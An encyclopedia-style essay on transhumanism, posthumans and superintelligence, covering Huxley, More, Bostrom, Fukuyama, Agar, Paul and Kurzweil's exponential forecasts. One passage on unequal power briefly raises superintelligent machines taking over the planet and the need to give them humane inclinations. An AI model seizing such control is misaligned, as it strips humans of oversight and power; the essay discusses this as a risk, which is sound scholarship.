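# Transhumanism and the claim that a posthuman future lies beyond human understanding

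## What it means to transcend human nature

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. Its adherents write about ending ageing, raising intelligence, widening the range of human emotion and, in the most extreme case, moving minds out of biological brains. Many expect this to lead to beings that no longer count as human, either descended from people or built by them. Some writers also claim that such minds would be so far beyond ours that nobody alive today can know anything about the world they will make. We would then face a *societal event horizon*, a point after which society will work in ways that people living before it cannot foresee or understand. This claim often appears alongside transhumanism, but the two need different arguments.

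### From Huxley to the transhumanist movement

The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, proposed the name "transhumanism" in a five-page essay, *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015). The essay begins with the claim that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings. Huxley compares people to a managing director who never applied for the job, because they steer the future of evolution on earth whatever they do. He thought their task was to realize human possibilities as fully as they can. He also believed that even the most fortunate people live far below capacity, and that the exploration of human nature had scarcely begun.

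Huxley's remedies are modest for so large a theme. He wants better education, handsome towns instead of depressing ones, a policy to slow population growth, and "techniques of spiritual development". He suggests that people could learn mystical ecstasy as they learn dancing or tennis. None of these proposals alters the body or the brain, and his formula is "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet he ends the essay by promising an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man, the *Homo erectus* population whose fossils were found near Beijing. The comparison fits badly with the formula, because Pekin man belonged to another species and his differences from us were not due to education.

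The anthropologist Abou Farman points out in his encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022) that Huxley moved among scientists and eugenicists who speculated freely about space travel and reproductive technology. Huxley left these subjects out of this essay, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about altering bodies. But it does show that the word "transhumanism" once named a programme that did not depend on altering them.

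The technological sense developed separately. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who promoted cryonics (storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), used "transhuman" in a 1972 book. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, took the word to mean "transitional human". In 1990 the philosopher Max More derived "transhumanism" from "transhuman", as he recalls in the mailing-list post *Re: Defining Transhumanism*. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) adds that Huxley's usage came to light only years later. More's 1990 definition covers any philosophy of life that seeks to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its "currently human form" and the limits of that form. It would do this through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values".

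More distinguishes transhumanism from humanism by its methods: humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, whereas transhumanists also want to use technology to overcome biological and genetic limits. By that test Huxley's 1957 programme is humanism, but the test is imprecise because More also counts psychological methods and the design of organizations as technology. Huxley wrote about man, whereas More's definition is about intelligent life, which might go on without people. (A later wording that More posted to the list refers to "our development" instead, which includes people again.) More sees human nature as one point along an evolutionary pathway, and thinks we owe it no allegiance. He thinks we can apply technology to ourselves and become something that the word "human" no longer describes.

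More and his associates built the Extropy Institute, the first explicitly transhumanist organization, around these ideas, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Farman sees an unresolved tension in the movement. Its members claim responsibility for humanity's future, but some of them also look forward to handing it over to machine intelligence. He traces this tension to Huxley's opening, where people both take charge of evolution and serve a cosmic process larger than themselves.

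He also describes transhumanists as believing that accelerating technology makes the change inevitable. Max More denies this, saying that progress is possible and desirable but not guaranteed. Each is probably right about some members of the movement. Transhumanism as More defined it is a goal, not a forecast, so a transhumanist can want humanity to outgrow its limits while doubting that it ever will.

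The meaning of "human nature" is disputed. The phrase suggests a fixed set of traits that make humans what they are, but according to Farman, a strong current in anthropology rejects the idea of such a set. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, places the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola among transhumanism's forerunners. In 1486, Pico imagined God telling the first man that he had no ready-made form and must fashion himself. On this view, a person who remakes himself is doing what humans do by nature, so "transcending human nature" means little. Transhumanists can avoid this problem by talking about exceeding limits, such as those on lifespan, memory or speed of thought, which does not require first settling what the essence of humanity is.

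### Posthumans and superintelligence

A *posthuman* is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities or way of life are no longer human. More describes posthumans as people freed from disease, ageing and inevitable death, who choose their own bodily form, think far better than we do and have more refined emotions. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) requires basic capacities that radically exceed ours, and allows for several origins. A biological human might become posthuman through many small augmentations, and an *upload*, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, might do so through further enhancement. A wholly synthetic artificial intelligence would also qualify. The word therefore covers both enhanced humans and machines that were never human, so a claim about one may not apply to the other.

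A *transhuman* is somewhere between human and posthuman. FM-2030 offered questionnaires that scored how transhuman a reader was, with points for travelling often, altering the body and rejecting traditional family life. Bostrom doubts these signs and thinks the concept is too vague to settle whether we are already transhuman. A transhumanist is just someone who accepts transhumanism.

Bostrom (1998), in the mailing-list post *FAQ*, defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect far better than the ablest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious. The later *Transhumanist FAQ* distinguishes weak superintelligence, a human intellect running faster, from strong superintelligence, which is better in kind. At a thousand times normal speed, an uploaded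 mind would do almost three years of thinking in a day. But no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into a human intellect, and there may be forms of intelligence as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Bostrom concedes that the boundary between the two forms may not be sharp. A person with enough time and scrap paper who made no errors could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, but might not understand the result.

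The conjecture about how superintelligence might arrive suddenly comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion* that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back further, to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and to Good's own description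 of the mechanism in 1959.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises do not establish whether each generation's gains would hold steady or shrink. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more capable, ability doubles in a little over seven generations and goes on doubling. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. His argument also concerns only the machines' ability, not whether people could understand what the machines were doing.

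In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist Vernor Vinge used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

### Three claims that pass for one

Talk of a posthuman future often mixes the following claims:

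- People, or the minds that succeed them, will transcend human nature.
- The resulting minds will exceed our frameworks, meaning the concepts and theories with which we make sense of things.
- We can therefore describe nothing about their world and make no plans for it.

One can accept that posthumans would transcend human nature and reject the claim that they would lie beyond human frameworks of understanding. An uploaded mind running at a thousand times normal speed would not age, could keep a backup copy of itself, and would have left human biology behind. It would still think human thoughts, only faster, and we could follow them if someone played them back slowly. A thousand subjective years of study every calendar year might well carry it beyond our understanding eventually, but that is an additional prediction and needs its own support. Bostrom offers some when he suggests that posthumans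 "may" have thoughts too large for a three-pound human brain. A writer could reserve the word "posthuman" for minds we cannot follow. The inference would then hold by definition, but the fast upload would no longer count as posthuman, and whether any posthumans will exist would become an open question.

Even if a mind is beyond our concepts, we can still describe some of its effects and plan for them. A town council may not understand any of the equations used at a nearby physics laboratory, but it can work out how much electricity the laboratory will draw, how many houses its staff will need and which road will be congested in the morning. Bostrom reasons in the same way about uploads. They could reproduce very fast by copying themselves, so resources could soon become scarce unless someone regulated the copying. His argument relies only on copying, cost and finite supply, so it does not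 require us to understand what the uploads think about.

A sufficiently advanced mind might find physics we have missed and escape the scarcity. This is a fair objection to that forecast, and Bostrom mentions that some people cite undiscovered laws as a reason to think even physics is an unsafe guide. But total unpredictability would follow only if the missing concepts affected *everything* we would want to know, which is much harder to show than that some concepts are missing. Bostrom also remarks that unpredictability is logically distinct from the abruptness of a singularity and would need a separate argument. He does expect speculation about the details of a posthuman world to fail, but a forecast that gets the details wrong can still be right in outline.

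### Four kinds of ignorance

"We cannot know what posthumans will be like" could mean at least four things, and ordinary life has examples of each.

A passenger who asks a good taxi driver to go to the railway station does not know which streets the driver will take. This ignorance of *actions* does little harm, because the passenger knows where the journey will end. A better driver's route is harder to guess, but the arrival is more certain. This holds only because the passenger named the destination. If the driver's aims were unknown, the passenger could not use the driver's skill to predict where the car would go.

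Ignorance of *outcomes* is the kind that hampers planning. A farmer, for example, may know exactly what she will sow, in which field and in which week, but not what she will harvest. Even her ignorance is only partial, because past yields give her a range to expect and she can insure herself against a poor harvest. The claim that nothing can be planned requires ignorance of outcomes on an enormous scale.

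A four-year-old who watches her parents sign for a mortgage sees them write their names and knows that the family will move to a new house. She can't explain what has happened because she lacks the *concepts* of debt, interest and title. She will learn them as she grows up. People who call posthumans incomprehensible disagree about, among other things, whether teaching or altered brains would let us learn the concepts we lack.

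Finally, ignorance of *values* is not knowing how good a life is. Suppose a man's friend has entered a silent monastery. The man may know the monastery's timetable and understand what prayer and silence are, but he cannot tell whether his friend now lives better than he does, or whether it would be right to join him. More information of the same sort would not settle this, even a film of every day his friend will spend there.

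## Fukuyama and Bostrom on whether human nature should be transcended

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, and Bostrom wrote a reply the same year. Both men thought technology might one day change people greatly, but they disagreed about whether this would be good for those who changed or for everyone else.

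### Equal rights and Factor X

Fukuyama made his name with *The End of History*, which presents liberal democracy as the outcome of political progress. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) warns that biotechnology might undermine liberal democracy. He argues that human nature is real, has given our species a stable continuity, shapes our basic values (along with religion), and limits which kinds of political regime are possible. A technology that alters human nature may therefore alter politics too. His model of what could go wrong is *Brave New World*, the novel by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, in which most people are content because their rulers have conditioned them to be.

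Fukuyama calls the quality that entitles every human being to the same dignity "Factor X". A reviewer in The Christian Century reports that it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, and complains that this leaves out faith, hope and love. Fukuyama did not think any one of these capacities is enough. Factor X is the whole they form together in a human being, so it is hard to say whether an altered human would still have it.

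Fukuyama makes the political argument most clearly in his magazine article *Transhumanism* (2004). When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, Americans did not include women or black people. Advanced societies slowly and painfully came to accept that simply being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this idea rests on a belief that we all share a human essence, and that differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence are unimportant beside it. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. He asks what rights the modified people will claim, and what rights they will have compared with those left behind.

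Fukuyama's argument could be a moral argument or a forecast. The moral argument is that equal rights depend on a shared human essence, so changing that essence would destroy the basis of equality. This requires Factor X to exist. The forecast is that people would stop treating one another as equals if some became visibly superior, because equal treatment depends on people *believing* they share an essence. This could come true even if Factor X is a myth. Fukuyama does not separate the two, and most of his critics have addressed the moral argument.

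Fukuyama also claims that our good traits depend on our bad ones: without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Changing one trait therefore changes others, and he concludes that "we will never be able to anticipate the ultimate outcome". His own examples count against a conclusion that strong. If we know that people without jealousy would not love, we have anticipated one important result of removing it. *All Too Human*, a review in *In These Times*, objects instead that if the genome is so intricate and fragile, genetic engineers will not get far with complex traits such as memory, and there will be few posthumans to fear.

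But even partial success by engineers might bring the tradeoffs Fukuyama dreads, such as a longer life with a duller mind, or freedom from depression with a loss of creativity. He thinks we deal fairly well with obvious dangers. Governments regulated nuclear weapons strictly from the beginning because everyone could see what they did. He is more afraid of treatments with clear benefits and subtle harms, which a society might accept one at a time without ever deciding to change human nature.

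In a talk in May 2002, Fukuyama proposed steering technology towards therapy and away from attempts to redesign the species. The line between the two is hard to draw. A vaccine gives a healthy child a resistance she was not born with, yet few people would call it a redesign. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent many diseases, but it would also produce people unlike any who have lived.

### Children designed by their parents

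The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to the genetic design of children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he worries that a person who knows that others programmed her genetic traits may feel less free to choose her own life. He also thinks that such design would upset the symmetry between free and equal people. A girl whose parents send her to piano lessons can argue with them and later quit. If they chose her genes for musical talent, they made that decision before she existed, and she can never make such a decision about them.

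Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answers that a child whose genes were chosen for her would have as much choice as if chance had picked them. She might have more, since health, intelligence and self-control tend to widen a person's options. He recalls predictions from the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilization would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origins. Those predictions proved false, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the technique helps a couple to conceive and does not select the child's talents. He makes a better comparison with playing Mozart to pregnant women. If this made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the ground that a child might later feel programmed to play the violin, even though she would have had no say in it either.

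Hans Jonas had similarly objected that the living would have the power to hold their defenceless descendants in bondage. Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology than ours and could undo whatever they disliked. This is plausible for a trait that doctors can reverse in an adult, but less so for one that affected how a child's brain grew, because the trait has already shaped the adult who considers reversing it. Neither Jonas nor Habermas gives an adult a reason not to alter herself.

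### Whether posthumans could have dignity

Critics who want bans on enhancement often say that it would degrade us. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Bostrom quotes at length, thinks that turning a man into something more than a man might dehumanize him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He expects people who master their own nature to end up like contented cows. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a readiness to commit murder, and that we are right to refuse them. He also points out that the citizens of *Brave New World* are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted them, so most of them are less able than we are. Bostrom is right about the novel, but Kass could answer that people might choose contentment over ability without being forced to.

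Bostrom responds to Factor X by separating two meanings of "dignity". It can mean moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, the quality of a person we admire. He sees no reason a posthuman could not have both. Some posthumans might be base, but so are some humans, and we do not usually take away people's freedom because a few will use it badly.

Bostrom suspects that Fukuyama treats respect as a fixed quantity, so that posthumans could gain moral status only if infants, disabled people or unenhanced adults lost some. The history of Western societies does not support this assumption, since they extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without lowering anyone else's. Fukuyama tells much the same history but thinks that it depended on a boundary between humans and non-humans. The history doesn't establish either man's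 view of posthumans, because the people who won equal status had the same range of abilities as those who had excluded them. No society has yet had to admit newcomers who were plainly more capable than all its existing members.

Bostrom also remarks that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, because we live in cities, telephone one another and know that stars are balls of burning gas. We have not lost our dignity through these changes. But a hunter-gatherer's baby raised in a city would learn to read and drive as easily as the other children. A child who could never catch up with her enhanced classmates, however well her teachers taught her, would be in a new position.

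### Species without essences

Biology offers a more direct objection to Factor X. Before Darwin, naturalists commonly thought that each species had an unchanging essence that made its members what they were. Biologists now treat a species as a branch on the tree of life, and an animal belongs to it through descent. A child who never learns to speak is human because she descends from humans. The philosopher of biology David Hull (1986), in *On Human Nature*, argues that variation is essential to species because natural selection cannot act without it. All living humans might happen to share some set of traits, but this would be largely an evolutionary accident. Hull concludes that anyone who bases ethics on human nature is basing it on "historical happenstance".

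This is a problem for Fukuyama. If a being needs Factor X to count as human, then some infants and some people with severe brain damage are not human, which he would certainly deny. If it doesn't, then not all humans share Factor X, and it can't explain why they all have equal rights. He could instead claim that human nature consists of *typical* traits, as five fingers are typical of the human hand. Hull's argument allows this, but a typical trait is by definition one that some people may lack.

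Hull's appeal to "happenstance" proves less than he seems to want, because our capacity to feel pain is also an accident of evolution, and it is still wrong to torture people. His argument rules out species membership as the source of rights, but not capacities such as feeling pain or making choices. It also removes any natural boundary that someone would cross in becoming posthuman, and the philosopher David Roden defines posthumans without appeal to a human essence.

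### Personhood as a threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that greater capacities bring greater rights. They might seem to if capacities are the source of rights, and that would make Fukuyama's worry worse. Agar (2012), a critic of Buchanan, describes his position in detail in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Buchanan says that a being has moral *standing* if it counts morally in its own right, and higher moral *status* than another being if it counts for more. A person is someone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Buchanan holds that everyone who reaches this threshold has the same status, however far beyond it they go.

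Enhancement can raise a being to the threshold of personhood. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives the example of scientists raising chimpanzees' capacities for autonomy and practical reason to the level of an adult human's. If those capacities are the basis of human rights, these chimpanzees have human rights. But a person who improves her reasoning further does not gain a higher moral status, just as a citizen old enough to vote does not get a second vote when she turns ninety. On Buchanan's view, equality does not require a common essence, and posthumans who can reason and answer for themselves would be our equals.

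Agar thinks there may be another threshold above personhood. A language school places its students in introductory, intermediate and advanced classes, and only a large difference in ability changes a student's class. Perhaps personhood works in the same way, so that all human reasoners fall in one class and a much better reasoner would belong to the next. Agar calls such beings *post-persons*. He argues that we could not describe what qualifies them, because anyone who understood the relevant kind of reasoning could do at least some of it and would already be a post-person. He compares this with properly understanding the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in mathematical logic, which requires being able to write out its key steps.

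We would then lack a concept that bears on how others should treat us. Agar thinks we can nevertheless infer that post-persons are probably possible. We already recognize three levels of moral status (rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons), and practical reason can be improved without limit, so it would be surprising if no level lay above ours. He adds that we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, just as he takes mathematicians' word that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

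This is weak evidence, although Agar rates the argument as moderately strong. Rocks have no moral status, so he is extrapolating only from sheep and people. An endless scale also doesn't need endless thresholds. Age, for example, keeps increasing after people reach voting age, but they don't gain further voting rights. His advice to defer is also risky, because slaveholders and colonial officials claimed a higher status based on superior reason too. Agar stipulates that the beings are sincere, but people deciding whether to obey them could not assume this.

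Agar thinks post-persons would be entitled to treat us worse than anything Fukuyama describes, even if they behaved with perfect justice. He starts from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's argument that in an extreme emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few people, such as workers at a nuclear plant who could prevent its reactor from destroying a town. Sacrificing post-persons might be harder to justify than sacrificing us, so we would be sacrificed first. Agar then extends the argument from preventing disasters to gaining benefits. We experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and post-persons might be equally entitled to experiment on us. Our only complaint would be against whoever created them. Since nobody has a duty to create such needy beings, he concludes that we should avoid any enhancement that might produce them.

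Whether the argument also allows people to be used for post-persons' benefit depends on why it is wrong to use people as we use monkeys. If it is wrong because people can reason and answer for themselves, it remains wrong when post-persons arrive. Agar prefers the explanation that people are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved. But on that explanation, if astronomers discovered post-persons on a distant planet, we would learn that we had never been safe from being used for their benefit, although nothing about us had changed. That seems a good reason to prefer the first explanation. Readers who think experiments on monkeys are wrong will reject the comparison altogether.

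Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radical enhancement could instead cause people to lose moral status. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) treats a serious debate about moral status as a likely sign that an enhancement is radical, but notes exceptions. For example, someone who could run at a hundred miles an hour would be radically enhanced, but nobody would think she had gained new rights.

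### Unequal power

Buchanan's threshold would give posthumans and humans equal moral status but not equal power. A billionaire and his cleaner are moral equals, but he can hire ten lawyers when she can afford none. Fukuyama's worry about unequal power does not depend on Factor X, and neither Hull nor Buchanan answers it.

Some of Bostrom's opponents predict that posthumans would enslave or slaughter ordinary humans, or that humans would strike first. Bostrom replies that societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that laws and institutions stop the strong from enslaving the weak. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle kill the shortest tenth, but they do not. He also expects a continuous range of differently modified people rather than two separate species.

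The example of height makes the problem look easier than it is. Tall people have no common interests to unite them, and a tall man has little advantage against the police. Courts and police forces can restrain even the ablest criminals because even they need other people's cooperation. Bostrom recognizes that this might change. He considers a being, or a small group, that could take over the planet, and suggests that superintelligent machines might raise the problem in a few decades. Their creators would have to make sure that the machines had humane inclinations, and a programmer would have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence was safer than the alternatives. These strict demands fit poorly with the paper's usual remedies of education, persuasion and social reform.

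Fukuyama also asks whether anyone could realistically refuse to follow if some people move ahead, a question Bostrom hardly touches. If one barrister in ten took a drug that let her work well for twenty hours a day, her colleagues would remain free to refuse it, but they would start to lose cases and then clients, and within a few years most of them might be taking it. Bostrom wants individuals to decide such things for themselves, but in this case their decisions put pressure on others. Wide access to the drug would keep the poor from falling behind, but it would not relieve the pressure on barristers who would rather not take it. Fukuyama adds that people in the poorest countries will probably have no access to such technologies.

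A government could respond to such pressures by limiting working hours, subsidizing a treatment or forbidding its use in competitive examinations.

### Bostrom's argument by small steps

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) addresses the separate question of whether posthuman lives would be worth living. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: *healthspan*, the capacity to remain healthy, active and productive; *cognition*, which covers intellect and special faculties such as the appreciation of music; and *emotion*, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and people. By this definition, a healthy four-hundred-year-old woman with an ordinary mind would be posthuman.

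Bostrom claims only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He leaves aside whether becoming posthuman is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so the paper does not answer Fukuyama on equality.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine themselves changing gradually. First your knee stops hurting, you concentrate better and you hear more in a piece of music. You replace four hours of television a day with playing in a jazz band and writing a novel. These changes are within the human range. By your 170th birthday, you and your friends speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts that unenhanced people cannot have. You listen to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad background music. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine such a life fades beyond this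 point. But each stage we can imagine seems better than the one before, so he thinks it plausible that the direction is good.

Bostrom supports the story with evidence that people already want what it describes. In one survey, 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later, 64 per cent said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom suggests that the second question felt more like a real choice. That is possible, but the mention of diet and exercise may also have led people to imagine a healthier old age. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. Another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. He concludes that old people, who know most about being old, generally think more life is worth having.

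Bostrom bases his argument about cognition on his impression that gifted people are especially eager to improve their gifts. A hundred dollars means less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a good musician seems to want more musical ability at least as much as a weak one does. He says it would be odd if the benefits stopped exactly where the human range stops. He concedes in a footnote that people who have worked hard to become good at something may have wanted it unusually strongly from the start, which would weaken the inference.

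Bostrom's evidence about emotion is even weaker, since nobody can report on feelings that no human has had. He compares us to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He also argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is vastly larger than the range of human ones, and that it would be strange if the smaller range already contained all the best lives. He imagines a tribe in a narrow valley who learn from a sage that plains, forests and a sea lie beyond the ridge. The tribe could reasonably expect to find valuable things there.

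A larger range of possible lives contains more terrible lives as well as more splendid ones, and Bostrom himself says that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument supports the claim that good posthuman lives are possible, but it does not show that anyone who tried to become posthuman would end up with one. Bostrom's story can't show this either, because he wrote it so that every change turned out well.

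As you improve in Bostrom's story, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones, with whom you discuss things that "now seem to you" more important than football. Bostrom passes over this detail, but by the time you judge this to be an improvement, you have already changed. At the start, you might have seen only that you were going to lose your friends.

### Judging a change that alters the judge

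Bostrom recognizes that a person might not survive the transformation. It may have been better to be Joseph Haydn than Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would gain nothing by becoming Haydn if he had to lose all his memories and character. A person who became posthuman could keep her memories and character. Bostrom thinks her identity is safest if she freely chooses each step, the changes come slowly and add capacities without removing any, and she keeps her memories, many of her desires and many of her relationships. He also compares the transformation to growing up, since people change enormously after infancy and nobody thinks this is a misfortune for them.

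The comparison with childhood helps only up to a point, because a baby has no marriage, vocation or religion to lose, and the adults around her know what she will become. Bostrom therefore adds that we should not judge enhancement more strictly than we judge emigration or religious conversion. These are better comparisons, because adults sometimes give up most of what they valued and are glad they did. But an emigrant can read letters from people who went before her, while early posthumans would have no such accounts to consult.

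In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate improvements but objects to radical enhancement, mainly because we would lose what we value. He argues that experiences humans are right to value may have no value for beings of a very different kind, so a person who changed too much would lose touch with what had made her life good. For example, a woman who has loved her slightly flat amateur choir for twenty years might hear little except mistakes if she acquired an ear a hundred times finer than anybody else's.

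Bostrom replies to cases like this that people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and that a well-designed enhancement would leave the old capacities intact. This might preserve the singer's pleasure in the music, but her place among the other singers is harder to preserve, because it depended partly on their all finding the same passages difficult. Bostrom allows that for some people such a loss would be a decisive reason not to become posthuman. He imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom treats this as a special case, but Agar's objection is a reason to think it may be common, since many people are most attached to others who would not change with them.

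The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty about the decision in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose that you can become a vampire, and that all your friends have done it and warmly recommend it. The usual way to make a rational choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. You can't do that here because you don't know what it is like to be a vampire, and you could find out only by becoming one. Becoming one would also change your preferences, so you would have to decide whether to use the values you have now or those you will have later. Paul thinks that ordinary choices, such as having a first child, can have this structure too.

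Our ignorance of posthuman values poses a serious problem for a theory that Bostrom discusses, which holds that something is valuable for you if you would value it when perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. You could become perfectly acquainted with a posthuman emotion only by having it, and you would then be posthuman. Your approval might be a product of the change, just as people would approve of a drug whose only effect was to make them glad that they had taken it.

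One of Bostrom's own examples shows that people's approval of a change after it happens is weak evidence that they should have chosen it. Able-bodied people often say that they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives well worth living. Bostrom uses this to argue that the people who live a life are the best judges of it. He is probably right, and their testimony is good evidence that the life is worth living. But it gives nobody a reason to become paraplegic, because a life can be worth living without being worth exchanging one's present life for.

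Paul's argument concerns choices that depend on what an experience will be like, and people can have other reasons for taking a step towards the posthuman. Someone who takes a drug to avoid dementia at eighty knows what she is avoiding, and if the drug gives her two hundred healthy years, she will spend the first of them much as she spent the year before. Bostrom's case for a longer healthspan therefore survives Paul's argument well, but his case for new emotions does not, since nobody can compare them with anything. His case for enhanced cognition lies somewhere in between. Small steps help with cognition because a person can try a slightly better memory and decide whether to continue, but they help less if each step makes her more inclined to take another, whatever her earlier self would have thought.

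Paul suggests that one might choose a transformation to find out what it is like. That seems a respectable reason for an adult to take a risk with her own life, but it would be a poor reason to change a child or a whole society.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom returned to the value of posthuman life in *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which he supposes that technology has solved every practical problem it can solve. He concedes that human effort would then lose most of its point. Machines would do the paid work, and much of what people do in their free time would become unnecessary. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill had the same effect, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into the brain. Pleasure and rich experience would survive easily, but he finds purpose the hardest value to secure.

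In 2008 Bostrom briefly answered the fear that posthumans would run out of worthwhile things to do by saying that they could take on harder challenges. His later book shows why this is not enough. However hard the challenge, a machine could meet it better, so nothing would depend on whether anyone tried. His main remedy is artificial purpose, such as players accept when they agree to the rules of a game. He also thinks ties to other people might still give people reasons to act, because a friend may want something from you in particular.

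Some people already live partly in this way. A climber spends three days reaching a summit that a helicopter could reach in ten minutes, and she does not feel that this makes her climb pointless. A surgeon whose patients no longer need her is worse off. She could go on operating as a kind of sport, but she valued her work because patients would have died without her.

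## Kurzweil's dated forecast that humans will outgrow biology

Bostrom argued that some posthuman lives would be worth living, but he left open whether anyone would ever live one. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks many people alive today will. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with machines by 2045. He calls the merger the Singularity, a word he took from Vinge. He set out the forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

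In the first book, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries repair organs, fight infections and add circuits to the brain. The non-biological share of a person's thinking grows until it far exceeds the biological share. Kurzweil thinks engineers will be able to copy a whole brain into a computer by about 2040, but he expects most people to convert gradually. In the second book he adds layers of artificial neurons that run on remote computers and exchange signals with the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks these people will still be human, because he believes it is human nature to go beyond our limits. But they would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, since their capacities would far exceed anything people can now reach.

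### Extrapolating exponential trends

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) writes that the price, speed and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential curves, even through wars and depressions. He attributes this to engineers using the latest technology to build the next. He doesn't claim to know which company will win a market or when there will be peace in the Middle East.

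A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil's main example is the amount of computation a dollar buys, which he traces back to the machines that counted the US census of 1890. Five technologies have sustained this growth since then: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly at first, then fast, and then levelled off, in what he calls an S-curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to look for an alternative, and transistors took over. Moore's law, by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth technology, and Kurzweil expects a sixth to follow.

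Kurzweil based the year 2045 on a calculation of how much computing power money would buy. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and in 2005 he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by around 2020. By the mid-2040s, he expected the same money to buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as ten billion brains. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He thought a change of this size deserved the name Singularity.

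Going from 10^16 to 10^26 takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months for twenty-five years. If computing per dollar doubled every two years instead, the same growth would take until about 2086. The date depends much less on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching the brain took a thousand times more computation than he thinks, the ten extra doublings would add only seven and a half years at his rate.

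One such critic, the forecaster Theodore Modis, holds that real growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. The two curves are very hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only a tenth below the exponential curve that matched its beginning, and ordinary scatter in the data could hide that gap. Kurzweil accepts that every single technology follows a logistic curve. He replies that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, and that the physical limits of computing lie trillions of times beyond our present intelligence. The two men therefore disagree about whether a successor will arrive on time. In computing, one has done so four times, so a fifth is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed.

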